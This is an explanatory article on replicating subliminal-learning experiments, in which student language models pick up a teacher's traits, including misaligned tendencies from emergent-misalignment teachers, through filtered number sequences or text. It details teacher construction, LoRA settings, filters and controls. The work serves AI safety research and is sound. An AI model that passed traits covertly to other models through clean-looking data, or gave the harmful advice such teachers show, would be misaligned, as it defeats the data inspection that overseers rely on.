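# Replicating behavioural transfer experiments in AI safety: what has to be reported

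## How a behavioural transfer experiment works and what it means to repeat one

Behavioural transfer occurs when a trait of one language model (the teacher) appears in a second model (the student) that trains on the teacher's outputs or under its supervision. The trait may be harmless, such as a liking for one animal, or worrying, such as a tendency to give harmful advice. Some transfer is unsurprising, since a student that trains on essays praising owls will probably praise owls. Most of the research concerns subliminal learning, a more surprising case in which the training data have no meaningful connection to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) and published a version in *Nature* in 2026. In their best-known experiment, a teacher with a preference for owls produced only number sequences, and a student that trained on those numbers named the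 owl as its favourite animal more often than it had before training.

The finding matters for AI safety because language models now prepare much of the training material for other models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) mentions synthetic training data, the filtering of pretraining text, preference labels and the judging of outputs. If traits can pass through data that look clean, inspecting the data is not enough. The effect also depends on details that short descriptions tend to leave out, and small changes can remove it. Another group can therefore test a claimed result only if the original group reported those details. The owl experiment illustrates which details are needed.

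### From the base model to the training data

The experiment starts from a base model, which here means the exact checkpoint (a saved set of weights) from which the researchers make both the teacher and the student. Cloud and colleagues used GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that OpenAI hosted, for their main number experiment. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose weights Alibaba publishes. Several later groups have used that Qwen model or Google's Gemma-3-4B-it.

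"Base model" can also mean a model that has only been pretrained, before anyone has tuned it for conversation. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, uses the term this way, as does *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). "Pretrained-only model" is a clearer name. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is not a pretrained-only model, since it has already been instruction-tuned, yet many transfer experiments use it as their base model. Shortened names add to the confusion. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sometimes calls the Instruct model "Qwen2.5-7B", which is Alibaba's name for a separate, pretrained-only release. A link to the exact files shows which model was used. The links in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden,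 Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) show that its Qwen and Gemma files were copies from Unsloth, a maker of fine-tuning software, and not the developers' own uploads.

The researchers next turn the base model into a teacher. The simplest method is a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The owl prompt opens with "You love owls. You think about owls all the time", names owls as the model's favourite animal, and instructs it to fill its answers with that love. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so without it the teacher is the base model again. Fine-tuning gives the model its trait through further training, which does change the weights. A third method adds a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activations while it runs. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their teachers, while Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*,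 used a steering vector. A replicator needs to know the method and, depending on which it is, the full prompt, the training examples, or the vector and the layer where it is added.

Misaligned teachers often come from fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment, which is harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the task in the training data. Betley and colleagues, whose 2025 work Nief and colleagues summarise, found that a model became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task such as writing insecure code. Using such a teacher adds an earlier training run to the experiment, and the report should include that run's data, settings and tests.

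With the owl prompt in place, the teacher continues number sequences. Feng and colleagues print a typical request, for up to ten more values after 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, each of at most three digits and separated by commas. Their owl teacher's reply began 654, 823, 571, 298, 436. Cloud and colleagues sampled 30,000 completions from each teacher. The teacher's output depends on the wording of the requests, the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model departs from its most probable next token, and the data seed, the random number that fixes which sequences come out. Nief and colleagues count about 640,000 possible requests in their setup. Van der Weijden and colleagues sampled at temperature 1.0 with a data seed of 42.

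A filter then discards completions that break the format. In the original experiment, it removed 23% to 38% of them, depending on the teacher, leaving roughly 18,600 to 23,100. Cloud and colleagues drew 10,000 at random from each teacher's remaining completions so that every teacher supplied the same amount of data. As a control, they also produced a set of the same size from GPT-4.1 nano with no system prompt.

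Research groups filter for different things. Van der Weijden and colleagues check only the format of the number sequences (digits, separators and the count of values). In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) added a second pass in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged any sequence with a conceivable link to the trait, such as a 9 for a cat's nine lives. The second pass makes hidden references a less plausible explanation for transfer. It also changes which examples reach the student, so anyone repeating the experiment needs the filter's rules and, if a model judges the examples, its prompt.

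### Training the student

The student starts from the same base model and trains on the 10,000 pairs of request and reply. The owl prompt does not appear in these pairs. In symbols, let *x* be a request, *s* the owl prompt and *z* the teacher's reply. The teacher samples *z* from p_teacher(z | x, s). Training then adjusts the student's trainable weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = −E[log p_student(z | x)],

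where E is the average over the data set. Morgulis and Hewitt state the procedure in this form and compute the loss on the reply alone. Training thus makes the teacher's numbers more probable in a model that does not have *s* in front of it.

Most experiments on open models do not retrain all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The method freezes the original weights and trains a small addition, the adapter. For one weight matrix W₀ with *d* rows and *d̃* columns, the new matrix is

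W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *d̃* columns. Only B and A change during training. The rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *d̃* and sets the adapter's capacity, while α sets the scale of its contribution. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million entries, but a rank-8 adapter for it trains only 64,000.

The formula divides α by *r*, so reporting only the rank does not determine the size of the update. The settings of three groups that base their work on Cloud and colleagues' pipeline show how much experiments described as using "the same pipeline" can differ.

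| Setting | Nief and colleagues | van der Weijden and colleagues | Blank and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank r | 1 to 512 | 8 | 8 |
| α | equal to r | 8 | 32 |
| Factor α/r | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Learning-rate schedule | linear, 5 warm-up steps | linear, 5 warm-up steps | cosine |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Batch size | 66 | 66 | 8 per device |

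With 10,000 examples and a batch of 66, one pass takes about 152 weight updates and the full run about 455. The batch size in the last column is not enough to calculate the number of updates, which also depends on how many devices run in parallel and how many batches the software accumulates before each update. Such gaps are easy to overlook, and often the missing details can be found only in released code, which Blank and colleagues provide.

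Training has its own random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students per trait on the same 10,000 examples, each with a different training seed, so their error bars show how much students vary when the data stay fixed. Nief and colleagues generated new data with each of six data seeds, so their error bars include the variation between data sets. Readers can't tell these designs apart if a paper reports only that it used "five seeds".

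### Chat templates and the three places for a system prompt

A chat model continues a string of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The chat template converts a list of messages into that string and adds control tokens that mark where each speaker begins and ends. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, for example, were tuned from the same pretrained model but with different control tokens. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong control tokens makes such models perform far worse.

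Some templates also insert a default system prompt when the user supplies none. The Qwen model's default is "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." "No system prompt" in a methods section may therefore mean either an empty string or this default text.

The ambiguity matters because a system prompt can enter the experiment at three stages. During data generation, the teacher gets the owl prompt, while the control data may be generated with no system prompt or, as in the work of Blank and colleagues, with a neutral one. During student training, the owl prompt is gone, but the template's default may take its place, as it did in the original Qwen runs according to Nief and colleagues. At evaluation, researchers again choose whether to set a system prompt. Feng and colleagues send the question as a plain user message, so the Qwen default applies, as it did in training.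 The owl prompt gets the most attention in published accounts because it creates the teacher. The training and evaluation prompts are easy to set without noticing, and a mismatch between them can be enough to weaken or remove the effect.

### Asking for the favourite animal

To test the student, the researchers ask for its favourite animal in many different wordings and count how often it answers "owl". Nief et al. and van der Weijden et al. both use 50 questions and sample 100 answers to each, which gives 5,000 answers per student. Feng et al. use 50 questions with 20 answers each.

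Experimenters need a rule for which answers count as naming the animal. Feng and colleagues accept the animal's name as a whole word, in the singular or plural. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also counts synonyms. Nief and colleagues look for the target string, and note as a weakness of this method that students with a wolf preference often answer "wolverine". A trait can also go undetected because of the question asked. When asked for their favourite animal in one word, many of Feng and colleagues' students replied "Qwen", but they mentioned the target animal when answering everyday requests. Tang and colleagues use the probability that the next token is the animal's name for this measure instead of sampling answers, so their percentage is not a share of answers.

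The count means little without a comparison. In one set of runs by Nief and colleagues, the untrained Qwen model named the owl in 1.3% of answers, and a student with a rank-8 adapter did so in 10.9%. The rise is clear, but fine-tuning on any set of numbers might change how a model answers questions. Tang and colleagues found, for example, that longer training damaged their students' general language ability whether or not the teacher had a preference. Experiments therefore need a control student, trained in the same way on numbers from a model without the trait. Morgulis and Hewitt claim transfer only when the probability of the target is higher than in both the untrained model and the control. This standard is better because a comparison with the untrained model alone cannot separate the owl preference from the general effects of training on numbers.

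### Three ways to repeat the experiment

The word "replication" is used for studies that test different things. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines three related terms for all fields. Reproducibility means getting consistent computational results from the same data, code and conditions. Replicability means getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each obtain their own data. Generalizability means the extent to which results hold in other contexts. These definitions fit transfer experiments, with the complication that a model generates the data. A group that has the original code but not the original number sequences must sample new ones, which moves it from reproducing the study towards replicating it.

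Repeating the experiment with the original number sequences, checkpoint, code and seeds should produce a new student with nearly the same percentages as the old one. The National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many such cases, although hardware can cause small deviations in fine-tuning. The code of van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, switches between two number formats depending on the graphics card. Success shows that the record is complete and that the published figure came from the published procedure, but the interpretation of that figure may still be wrong, because any bug or missing control is repeated too. If the repeat fails, the first thing to suspect is a problem with the record, perhaps an unstated setting or a changed software library. The failure is weak evidence about whether a student can pick up a preference for owls from number sequences.

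Many direct reruns, which use the original code and settings as far as these are available, are not quite exact repeats. Van der Weijden and colleagues ran the original code with few changes but generated their own data, so the fair test was whether their results agreed with the original ones within measurement uncertainty. By that test, they confirmed the general finding for animals in Qwen, though some effects differed in size.

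In a replication with **independent code**, a second group writes its own programs from the published description. Under the National Academies' definition, two studies replicate if their results are consistent given the uncertainty inherent in the system. In the owl experiment, the new student would have to beat both the untrained model and the control by a margin compatible with the spread across data seeds and training seeds. A programming error in the original is very unlikely to produce such a match, so a successful replication is stronger evidence than a successful exact rerun. A failure is harder to interpret because the original result may have been false, the new data seed may have been unlucky, or the description may have omitted a detail such as a fourfold difference in adapter scale.

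A successful repetition can also leave the original conclusion in doubt. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaks at an intermediate adapter rank and vanishes under full fine-tuning, and they concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. Feng and colleagues reproduced the peak with the same learning rate, on data released by Blank and colleagues. The peak disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, and they reject Nief and colleagues' conclusion.

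A third kind of study keeps the design but changes what is tested, such as the model or the trait. van der Weijden and colleagues replaced animals with actors and politicians, and numbers with chess moves. They also added Mistral's Ministral-8B, which showed almost no effect. A positive result in such a test widens the original claim, while a negative result limits the claim without refuting it, so van der Weijden and colleagues describe their findings as a qualification of the earlier work.

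The more things a replication changes at once, the harder a failure is to interpret. When Tang and colleagues moved the experiment to Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly documented models, they switched to pretrained-only models, fine-tuned teachers and next-token probabilities as the measure. They found transfer, but if they hadn't, they would have needed further runs to work out which of these changes was responsible.

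## Theory and mechanism studies on why the exact base model matters

Moving the owl experiment to a different base model is one of the easiest ways to lose the effect. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this in their original paper, a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. The theorem's assumptions show which facts about the base model a replicator needs.

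### The one-step argument

Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model. The teacher has weights θ₀ + d, where d is a small change that gave it the trait. For a fixed set of training inputs, let f(θ) be the list of outputs of a model with weights θ. The Jacobian J, taken at θ₀, is the table of rates at which each output changes with each weight. Because d is small, the teacher's outputs are close to f(θ₀) + Jd.

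The student starts at θ₀ and minimises half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. At the start the two differ by Jd, so one gradient step with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

Δ = ηJᵀJd.

The dot product with d measures whether this step goes the teacher's way:

d · Δ = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖².

Because a squared length cannot be negative, the student moves in the teacher's direction or, at worst, at a right angle to it, whatever the inputs are. The right angle occurs only when Jd = 0, which means that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on its outputs for these inputs.

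Suppose a model has two weights and its output on number prompts is their sum, so that J = (1, 1), and the teacher's weights differ from the base model's by d = (3, −1). The teacher's output is then higher by 2. The student is trained only on this difference, which raises both its weights by 2η. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's update with d is 6η − 2η = 4η, still positive.

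The link to the trait comes from how the teacher got d. If d was a small gradient step that increased the teacher's preference for owls, then a student step with a positive component along d also increases, to first order, the student's preference for owls, even though the data contains no references to owls.

With different starting weights the guarantee disappears. Suppose that the student has the same architecture but starts at φ₀, with its own Jacobian K. The gap between the outputs is now f(θ₀) − f(φ₀) + Jd, and the step is

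Δ = ηKᵀ[f(θ₀) − f(φ₀)] + ηKᵀJd.

The first term trains the student to imitate the other base model in general and is unrelated to owls. The second term carries the trait, but its dot product with d is η(Kd) · (Jd), which can have either sign. If the architectures also differ, d is not a direction in the student's weight space.

### Where real fine-tuning departs from the argument

The theorem assumes identical starting weights, small changes and direct matching of outputs. The usual owl experiment satisfies only the first condition. Its student trains on sampled number sequences instead of the teacher's full output probabilities. The student's step still has a non-negative component along d when averaged over enough samples, but 10,000 filtered sequences give a noisy estimate of that average. Most groups also use two methods that can each remove the guarantee: the Adam optimiser, which rescales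 the step for each weight separately, and a LoRA adapter, which limits the directions in which the student's weights can move.

A more basic problem is that the theorem, read literally, does not cover prompted teachers, which the best-known version of the experiment uses. A prompted teacher has the same weights as the base model, so d is zero.

Real training also takes hundreds of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original proof as a local statement that holds near the shared starting point. As the teacher's distance d from that point grows, its outputs at first become more distinctive, which gives the student a clearer signal. Further out, the linear approximation fails, and many different weight changes could produce similar outputs. The length and learning rate of a teacher's fine-tuning therefore affect how much a student can recover.

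*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested whether the one-step effect lasts over multiple training steps. The experiments used small networks and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to read digits through the ten outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. Over 100 seeds, students reached an average digit accuracy of 55%, compared with 10% for guessing.

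The student's actual gradient and the gradient that would have improved its digit reading agreed in sign on 78% of steps. The agreement was very slight. The average cosine was 0.0075, where 0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction. When the researchers removed just this shared component from the updates, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the one-step effect accumulates over training, at least in small networks. Final accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across seeds, so a single run can mislead even when teacher and student start with identical weights.

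### Which parts of the network have to match

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a similar MNIST experiment with and without shared starting weights. The student reached 75.16% with them and 9.52% without them, and the group called shared initialisation a strict prerequisite.

Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, reject that conclusion. They gave the student fresh random values in one part at a time and repeated each test with 20 seeds. New values in the hidden layers weakened transfer, but it recovered once the network had enough extra outputs. New values in the auxiliary head, the final layer that produces the extra outputs, suppressed most of the transfer. New values in the class head, the final layer that produces the digit outputs, reduced accuracy to chance regardless of the number of extra outputs.

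Their explanation is that the auxiliary head takes a set of random measurements of the last hidden layer. A student that matches enough of these measurements has to reproduce the teacher's internal representation, whatever its hidden layers' initial weights. The class head must then read that representation, but student training never adjusts it, so any mismatch with the teacher's class head is permanent. With both heads shared, transfer also occurred when the student had one hidden layer more or fewer than the teacher, and when it was a convolutional network, a different architecture built for images. Transfer mostly failed in students that were much too narrow or too wide.

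The two groups' results are compatible if the student in Li and colleagues' experiment received a new class head along with new hidden layers, since a new class head alone is enough to stop transfer. Brockers and colleagues also found that shared initial weights do not guarantee transfer. When they made the last hidden layer very large, transfer to identically initialised students failed, mainly because the auxiliary head drifted during training.

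It is unclear how far this applies to language models, which have no separate heads and use one output layer to score every token, whether number or animal. Brockers and colleagues suggest that the number tokens could act as the auxiliary head and the animal tokens as the class head. Traits might then transfer between two models with compatible output layers, even if their internal layers differ. The paper leaves open whether this could work between model families with different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens.

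### The system prompt as a steering vector

Blank and colleagues propose that a teacher's system prompt, such as "You love cats", acts much like a single steering vector, and that the student learns this vector from the numbers the teacher generates. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B-it, and transfer was much weaker in Gemma.

The teacher's vector is the average difference in the base model's internal activations when it runs on the number requests with the cat prompt rather than a neutral prompt. The student's vector is the average difference in activations between the fine-tuned student and the base model, both under the neutral prompt. Over the first 1,000 training steps, the student's vector became closely aligned with the teacher's. For control students, the cosine between the two vectors stayed near 0.1.

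Interventions tested whether the vectors cause the transfer:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Generate numbers with the teacher's vector and no cat prompt | Students still acquire the preference |
| Keep the cat prompt but remove the vector during generation | Students acquire almost none of it |
| Add the student's vector to the untrained model | The model names cats far more often |
| Undo the student's shift along its vector | Over half of the preference disappears |

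The evidence that the prompt acts *only* as a vector is weaker. On the teacher's number sequences, the cat prompt lowers the base model's average loss per token by 0.141. The vector, added at a single token position, lowers it by 0.045, about a third as much. Blank and colleagues accept that the vector does not explain the whole effect. They also used different layers and strengths in different tests, so a replicator needs to know the layer and strength for each intervention.

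The one-step algebra fits this account. If the teacher's activations differ from the base model's by a vector v, and J now describes how the outputs respond to those activations, the gradient pushes the student's activations along JᵀJv, whose dot product with v is again a squared length. Blank and colleagues found a small, consistent component of this kind in the gradients.

Their account also predicts which prompts will fail to transfer a preference. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer better when the vector steered the untrained model more strongly, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs never made Qwen name the animal, and those preferences did not transfer. The peacock vector steered well, but the preference transferred only when training ran for 10 passes over the data instead of 2.

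However, Feng and colleagues later obtained strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same Qwen model, with a rank-1 adapter and a tuned learning rate. A failed steering test therefore predicts failure under one training recipe but does not show that the model cannot learn the trait.

Blank and colleagues explain the dependence on the base model by separating two effects of the cat vector. It makes a model talk about cats, and it also shifts the model's number choices in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the number shifts, which are linked to cats only in a model with the same internal geometry. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reaches the same requirement by treating the teacher as essentially a random network when it generates data. On that view, teacher and student must share the arbitrary structure that turns a preference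 into a pattern of numbers. This would also explain Cloud and colleagues' finding that shuffling the numbers within the replies destroys the signal.

### Number sequences and a different base model

Blank and colleagues tested the prediction directly by exchanging number data between Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Four of the six students named the target animal less often after training than before. The largest increase was for dogs, from 11.9% to 13.2%.

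Membership of the same family did not help either. They trained Qwen2.5 students of other sizes on the 7B model's cat numbers:

| Student | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| 3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| 7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| 14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |

A report that names only "Qwen2.5" thus omits information needed to tell whether to expect a very large effect or none. The result is consistent with the idea about compatible output layers, because models of different sizes have output layers of different shapes.

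Training on much more data can produce a small transfer effect between model families. Feng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, a hundred times the usual amount. The student then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. Each setting had only one seed, and the Llama student was compared with the untrained Llama, not with a control student. Still, a null result from 10,000 examples does not show that transfer between two models is impossible.

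Models from different families differ in tokenizer, training data and architecture as well as starting weights. An informally published experiment on PolyPythias isolates the starting weights better. The suite contains ten pretrained-only versions of one 410-million-parameter model, which differ only in the random seed that sets the initial weights and the batching of the training data.

The experimenter used five of the seeds as both teachers and students, and used steering vectors to make the teachers favour entertainment topics. The training data came from 10,000 questions, each with two existing answers, and the preferred answer was the one whose probability rose more under steering. The results did not show the pattern expected if shared starting weights were decisive, in which each student learns most from the teacher with its own seed. Two seeds both taught and learned the trait, while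 the other three did little of either. A confusion-matrix test, which compares matched pairs with all the others, detected an average same-seed effect early in training that later faded.

This experiment covers one trait and five seeds, and its data are ordinary English answers, which may contain cues that any model could use, so it is weak evidence against the theorem. But it suggests that some models are poor teachers or learners, in which case a near-null result such as the one on Ministral need not mean that the replicators made a mistake.

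### Transfer through open-ended answers

The strongest claims of transfer between base models come from data other than number sequences. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, the teacher, Gemma 3 12B, gave short answers to general requests. It was instructed to imbue its text with love for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Ronald Reagan. Keyword filters removed references to the target. GPT-5-mini then rated each remaining answer three times, and the experimenters discarded any answer it flagged even once.

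Students built on Qwen3 14B, OLMo2 13B and Gemma 3 4B all named the target as a favourite more often after training, as did Gemma 3 12B itself. Having a different base model did not clearly weaken the effect, and control students trained on clean data did not change.

The experimenters acknowledge that the method "isn't strictly subliminal", because the answers keep associations with the target. When asked for a metaphor for winter, the teacher that favoured the United Kingdom offered a grey tweed cloak. Any model trained on ordinary text can connect tweed with Britain, whereas the link between owls and a particular run of numbers exists only inside one model. The students' mistakes fit this reading. Some students trained on the Stalin data preferred Lenin, and some trained on the Catholicism data preferred Eastern Orthodoxy.

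Two checks support it. A commenter on the post gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples from each data set, excluding the most obvious ones, and asked it to identify the target. It recognised the United Kingdom and New York City, guessed Russia when the target was Stalin, and did not identify Catholicism or Reagan. Feng and colleagues examined a released corpus of the same type, with Catholicism as the target, and found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one row in 200. When they regenerated the data and filtered it with a stronger judge, students with a rank-1 adapter mentioned Catholicism about half as often, although this comparison used only one seed.

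Some of the effect survived the stricter filter, so the associations may be very subtle. But the experiment does not contradict the failures with numbers, because it tests whether models share associations learned from human text. A replication of it is much less sensitive to a change of base model than to a change of filter, whereas for number sequences the base model matters more.

### What a report must state about the base model

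A report should identify the starting weights of the teacher and the student separately, because the one-step argument depends on both. For open models, a link to the files should include the revision identifier, which points to one fixed version, because publishers can replace files under an existing name. Product names are much less informative. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that Cloud and colleagues sometimes saw transfer between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Shared starting weights would explain this, but readers can't tell from the names whether the two models share them.

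The report should also state whether each model is instruction-tuned or pretrained-only, and what later training it has had. Blank and colleagues compared the Instruct and Think variants of OLMo-3-7B, which differ in their later training. Steering vectors from each variant helped predict the other's number sequences, but less well than they predicted sequences from their own variant. They did not train students across the two variants, so it remains unknown how much behaviour would transfer between models that differ in this way.

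Quantised copies, which store each weight with fewer bits, raise a similar question. Suppose that the student starts at θ₀ + e, where e is the small rounding error that quantisation adds. The one-step update becomes ηJᵀJ(d − e), and its dot product with d is

η(‖Jd‖² − Jd · Je).

This is certain to be positive only if the rounding error changes the outputs less than the trait does (‖Je‖ < ‖Jd‖), so a strong trait may survive quantisation when a faint one does not. The same problem arises when a group generates the teacher's data at full precision but trains the student's adapter on a four-bit copy, so the report needs to state the number format used at each stage.

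A repackaged copy may have exactly the original weights, in which case e is zero. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, can confirm this. The report should also mention any change to the copy's tokenizer, vocabulary or output layer, because a mismatch in the final layer did the most damage in the small networks of Brockers and colleagues.

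## Case reports of published descriptions that left the teacher unclear

Even with the right base model, a replicator must turn it into a teacher, and published accounts do not always make clear how the original group did this. The best-documented misunderstanding is about the owl experiment.

### Two accounts of the owl teacher

Cloud, Le and colleagues announced *Subliminal Learning* in July 2025 with a paper, a code release, a forum post and a thread on X. According to the thread, the teacher "is finetuned to have a trait (e.g. liking owls)", but the paper's section on the owl experiment gave a system prompt. A reader planning follow-up experiments looked for the prompts used for this fine-tuning and found none in the paper or the code. The reader quoted both passages on the forum and asked whether the effect also occurs with fine-tuned teachers.

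The reader wanted to measure how much information a teacher can pass on, and had earlier suggested fine-tuning one to recite a made-up constant a couple of hundred digits long. The sensible next step was to repeat the owl experiment with a fine-tuned teacher, unless someone had already tried one, in which case the reader could go straight to measuring information transfer.

An author replied that the group had tried fine-tuned animal teachers and that "it works too", but conceded that this was "a bit hidden". A footnote on page 4 mentions that the group repeated the experiment without system prompts, instead fine-tuning the teachers on the evaluation questions, and a figure in the appendix shows the results. The thread's wording therefore fits an experiment that the group did run, though not the one in the paper's main text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*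 also describes the original work as using both fine-tuned and prompted teachers, and notes that later studies have often focused on prompted ones.

The terms are easy to confuse. In their question, the reader called the paper's teacher "prompt tuned", but prompt tuning usually means another method, which trains a short series of input vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The two readings lead to different experiments:

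| | Prompted teacher | Fine-tuned teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the preference | Text of the system prompt | Training on questions about favourite animals |
| Teacher's weights | Same as the base model's | Changed |
| System prompt while generating numbers | Owl prompt | None |
| Training runs before the student's | None | One |
| Details needed to rebuild it | Exact prompt and chat template | Questions, answers, learning rate, number of passes, seed |

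A reader who followed the thread's wording would have written a set of questions with owl answers, chosen training settings and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano before generating any numbers. Most of those choices would have been guesses, since the footnote, as the author quoted it, names the questions but no settings. A null result could then have meant that the teacher had learned the preference too weakly, or that training had moved it too far from the shared starting point. A reader who followed the paper's main text would have prompted an unchanged model with four sentences and started sampling. The original theorem covers only the fine-tuned teacher.

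Some evidence suggests that how a teacher is made affects what its students learn. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Ethan Hadley and Eren Gultepe compared prompted teachers with steered ones, using gemma-2b-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured how each student's adapter changed its internal activations. In students of a teacher steered to prefer cats, the change closely matched the teacher's steering vector at the layer where the experimenters had added it. Students of a teacher prompted to prefer cats showed no such match at any layer, although they learned the preference about as well or better.

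Hadley and Gultepe then froze the model and trained only a steering vector on each data set. The preference transferred with data from the steered teacher but not with data from the prompted teacher. The two kinds of student also differed in batch size and number of passes in Llama but not in Gemma, so the teacher is the likelier cause in Gemma. Blank and colleagues found a matching vector in students of prompted teachers, but they used other models and a vector computed from the system prompt itself. Neither group ran this comparison with fine-tuned teachers, so it is unknown how much following the thread's wording would have changed the student internally.

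Other accounts of the experiment also differed on how the teacher was made. Willison (2025), in a blog entry of 22 July, described a model "fine-tuned to love owls". The diagram he reproduced from the paper labels the teacher only as a model that loves owls, which could mean it was either fine-tuned or prompted. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* advised its readers to read "either the paper or the thread", and those who chose the thread would have concluded that the teacher was fine-tuned. Cloud and colleagues' own forum post correctly describes the owl teacher as prompted. So does Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a news report on the *Nature* version, but it names the model as GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4.1 nano, so a replicator working from it would use the wrong base model.

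A case like this shows that a gap existed and misled a careful reader, but not how common such gaps are. Public questions may undercount them. This reader noticed a contradiction and asked about it, but someone who saw only the thread would have had no reason to ask, and might have built the wrong teacher, found nothing and dropped the project. Public questions also overrepresent unclear descriptions, because people rarely post forum comments about methods sections that were clear. Estimating a rate would require sampling transfer papers and checking whether independent readers reconstruct the same teacher from each one.

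### A null result with passwords

How much information a teacher can pass on did get tested. A co-author who posts as mle 1 predicted on the forum that a password or number sequence of arbitrary length would be unlikely to transfer. The same reply said the group had failed to transmit "wealth seeking behavior", so even some broad dispositions had not transferred.

Another researcher on the forum then tried passwords directly. The teacher was a Qwen-2.5 instruct model whose system prompt listed eight passwords, each a UUID (a random identifier that software uses to label records). The student was the same model with an empty system prompt. The researcher repeated this with models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters.

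This teacher wrote no training data. Both models read the same requests and answers from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions with responses, and training pushed the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. The measure of the gap was the KL divergence. For a teacher that gives token *v* the probability p(v) and a student that gives it q(v), its usual form is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)],

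where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Each position in the text thus gives the student the teacher's full set of probabilities, where the owl experiment gives it one sampled token. If anything, this should make transfer easier.

The researcher then asked each student questions such as "what is password2?" and computed the negative log-probability of the correct identifier, which falls as the student becomes more likely to produce it. The value stayed around 100, about the same as for random identifiers not used in training, so the students had learned nothing measurable about the passwords. A standard random identifier contains 122 random bits, so a model that always got the format right and chose those bits uniformly would score about 85 in natural logarithms. The researcher concluded that a student can pick up a system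 prompt only if the prompt affects the model's "personality".

Another commenter asked whether the setup had been shown to work with a prompt such as "you like owls", and it had not. Without that check, the null result could have meant that passwords don't transfer, that these passwords were too long, or that the training could not transfer anything. The commenter suggested trying a password as short as one letter, or a much longer description of a personality.

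The missing check is called a **positive control**, a run of the same procedure on a case where the effect is already known to occur. Its value can be put in numbers. Let *q* be the chance that the procedure would reveal transfer if the trait can in fact transfer, and suppose that it never reports transfer where there is none. A null result then multiplies the odds that the trait does not transfer by

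1/(1 − q).

With an untested procedure, *q* might be 0.5, and a null result only doubles the odds. If a successful positive control raises *q* to 0.95, the same null result multiplies the odds by 20.

The researcher ran a follow-up with short words in place of the long identifiers, and in pairs. In one run the teacher's prompt contained "owl" and "eagle" served as the comparison, and in the other the roles were reversed. Pairing deals with the problem that a model may favour owls before any training. Let A be the student from the owl run and B the student from the eagle run. A suitable measure is

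[log p_A(owl) − log p_A(eagle)] − [log p_B(owl) − log p_B(eagle)].

A liking for owls that both students share adds the same amount to each bracket and cancels out.

This time there was transfer, and prompts of the form "you like", tested with the question "what do you like", produced far more of it than "password=" tested with "what is the password". Words more relevant to personality transferred more strongly, and larger models learned more than smaller ones.

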